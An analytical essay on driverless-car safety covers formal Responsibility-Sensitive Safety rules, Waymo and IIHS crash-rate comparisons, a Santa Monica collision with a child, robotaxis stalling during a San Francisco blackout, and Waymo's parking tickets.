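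*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that RSS describes motion in equations but never states its rules in logic, so nobody can work out what follows from them. The paper supplies a version in deontic logic, with an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that cars following RSS don't collide along the direction of travel, and carries the proof over to Python code for simulation. The proof doesn't cover sideways movements, which are the subject of the second rule.

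Even with a proof, safety depends on what the car knows. A car can't measure how hard the vehicle ahead can brake, and a vehicle that hits a wall stops faster than any brakes could stop it. The RSS model also needs correct positions and speeds. The bibliography of *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logical foundations, includes attempts to allow for uncertain perception and to calibrate the model on recorded human driving.

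IEEE 2846, a voluntary industry standard published in 2022, covers the assumptions that such models make about other road users, including how hard they might brake. It lists the kinds of assumption a developer has to consider, but it doesn't prescribe RSS or set the values. So unless a regulator intervenes, the developer chooses the value that can raise the number of cars a lane carries from 1,500 an hour to 3,700.

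### Do driverless cars crash less?

In the newest peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Waymo's own researchers (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compared the crash rate over 56.7 million driverless miles with the rate for human drivers in the same areas, based on police-reported crashes and mileage. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, and reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than average drivers would have had over that distance.

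The best independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, July 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Robotaxi companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while people often don't report real crashes. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers read the description of every reported crash from mid-2021 to 2024 and kept only those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, which they compared with 222 billion miles by human drivers. They excluded freeways from both sets of data.

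| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate as a multiple of the human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Hitting the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

The overall reduction is far too large to be due to chance. The cyclist figure is very uncertain because it comes from only three crashes. Waymo had no fatal crashes in this period, but at the human rate it would have had only about one, so this is weak evidence that its fatality rate is lower.

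The two rows on rear-end crashes fit the first RSS rule. A car that keeps its distance can nearly always avoid hitting the vehicle ahead, but it has much less influence on the driver behind. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a single-author preprint that covers all operators, reports a similar result without using mileage. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal.

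Teoh and colleagues estimate that self-driving cars are hit from behind 40 per cent less often than cars with human drivers, although the interval around that estimate just includes equality. Their figures don't show that cautious cars are hit more often because they brake when nobody expects it.

### Reasons to discount the numbers

Waymo and IIHS found almost the same reduction in injury crashes, 82 and 81 per cent, but from very different inputs. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and IIHS's is 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Adding unreported crashes would raise the rate by only about half, so most of the fivefold difference must come from the choice of area and other details. IIHS also counted fewer injury crashes involving Waymo's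 cars because it left out minor ones. I therefore trust the direction and rough size of the effect more than the agreement between the two percentages.

Empty cars also complicate the comparison with human drivers. Nearly half the Waymos in IIHS's sample had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42 per cent of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes cause injury. Having fewer people at risk is a real benefit, but it isn't evidence of better driving.

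The human figures include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues point out that beating this average doesn't make a car "safe". A stricter test would compare the cars with professional drivers. The group Impact NYC claimed that Waymo has a higher rate of crashes with serious injury or death than New York's for-hire fleet, but Miller (2026) rejects this claim. Waymo says no public data would support a full comparison with taxis. Its own figures imply only about three crashes with serious injuries in 271 million miles, so a few more or fewer would change the rate a lot.

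The results also apply only to Waymo on surface streets. Other companies don't have to publish their mileage, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. None of these researchers counted traffic rule violations.

### Was a lawful speed a careful speed?

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. The car had just dropped off a passenger at the school and turned left onto 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, came out between it and a large SUV, and ran across the street. The Waymo, driving at 17 mph, braked but hit her with its front right corner.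 She had minor injuries.

The speed limit there was 25 mph, up from 15 mph about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. The published facts don't justify the inference in Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* that the car was probably speeding moments before the crash. If the car left the slower zone at exactly 15 mph, a gentle acceleration of about 0.7 m/s² would have brought it to 17 mph before it had to brake.

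But those 2 mph may have mattered. According to Waymo, the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 before it touched the girl, as reported in Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School* (2026). Braking distance depends on the square of the speed. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes a distance proportional to 17² − 6² = 253, and stopping from 15 mph takes one proportional to 15² = 225. So a car driving at 15 mph that braked equally hard from the same point would have stopped just short of her. (This is only a rough guide, since she was moving too and a slower car would have arrived later.)

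The fourth RSS rule, about limited visibility, fits this situation better than the speed limit does. Suppose a child could step out 4 metres ahead, and the car reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s². The car could be sure of stopping only if it drove at about 11 mph or less. If it kept to that speed next to every row of parked or queuing cars, it would crawl through much of the city. Driving that slowly is much easier to justify outside a school at drop-off time.

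NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. The investigation also covers posted speed limits, which a car could obey without exercising appropriate caution.

### Stalled at dark traffic lights

Caution can also hold up traffic. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 such signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the cars sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before crossing. So many requests came in at once that replies were delayed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

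A queue of this kind grows quickly once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. If the staff can answer 240 requests an hour and 300 come in, 120 cars will be waiting after two hours, and the next one to ask will wait half an hour. On an ordinary day, with 200 requests an hour, cars would rarely wait long.

At least three Waymos also got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. The safety figures above are crash rates, so they don't count harm from delays like these.

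Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". But the design of the fleet may have contributed. Some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, and Stanford CIS points out that such a jam is hard to clear if the company treats each car as independent. Waiting for confirmation is a sensible precaution for a single car, but it can close streets when a few dozen cars do it in the same area.

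Waymo responded with a software update that gives its cars more information about regional power cuts, Smart Cities Dive reported. The update addresses only one kind of unusual event. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show and blocked it for hours (KQED, 2026).

### 8,309 parking tickets

Caution made the cars less efficient in the blackout, but when Waymo's cars break parking rules, the passenger benefits. City data that Gazetteer SF obtained for *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) show 4,178 tickets in San Francisco in 2025 and another 4,131 in 2026 by mid-July. There were 589 in 2024. The fines since January 2025 total $957,008, or about $115 per ticket.

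Many of these tickets come from picking up and dropping off passengers. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a robotaxi typically stops in a restricted zone if the only alternatives are a busy road or a spot far from the destination. In *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*, Herger (2026) argues that legal spots close to the passenger are nearly impossible to find in San Francisco. There is some support for this, since 577 of the tickets were issued at a single address near Fisherman's Wharf.

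A car with a strict ban on illegal stops would have to circle the block or make its passengers walk. Waymo's cars behave more like a planner that weighs the rule against other goals and decides to break it, although Waymo hasn't said that it made any such calculation. Stopping illegally saves the passenger time but delays other people. The largest group of tickets, 2,038, was for stopping in transit zones, and others were for obstructing traffic and blocking bike lanes. In 2024, Waymo's illegal parking and its collisions with transit vehicles delayed the city's transit service by more than two hours in total. That is a small delay for a whole year, but the number of tickets has grown about sevenfold since then, and the figure doesn't account for cyclists who have to swerve into traffic around a stopped car.

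The tickets don't show whether robotaxis park worse than human taxi drivers, because that would take ticket and trip numbers for both.

### Keeping to the limit when others don't

On many roads, a car that keeps to the speed limit is slower than the traffic around it. This delays its passenger only slightly. If the limit is 65 mph and everyone else drives at 75, a 10-mile trip takes 74 seconds longer. But other drivers have to deal with the difference in speed. If the next lane has 20 cars per mile, about 30 cars will overtake it during that trip.

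Researchers have long disputed whether this makes the slower car less safe. In 1964, David Solomon found that on US rural highways, cars much slower or much faster than average crashed more often. Later researchers questioned how many of his slow cars were simply turning or stopping. In Adelaide in 1997, Craig Kloeden and colleagues found that crash risk rose steeply above a 60 km/h limit but was not clearly higher for slower cars. Both studies looked at human drivers. The closest evidence for driverless cars is the IIHS figure on being hit from behind, which shows no increase, but it comes from city streets and doesn't include the speed of the surrounding traffic.

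A road can carry more cars when traffic slows, because the gaps between cars shrink. With the RSS formula and an assumed braking of 4 m/s² for the following car, a lane carries about 1,500 cars an hour at 20 m/s and about 1,200 at 30 m/s. With 8 m/s², it carries about 3,700 at 20 m/s and 4,100 at 30 m/s. So a fleet that holds all traffic to the speed limit could raise or lower the road's capacity, depending on how hard its developers assume the cars will brake.
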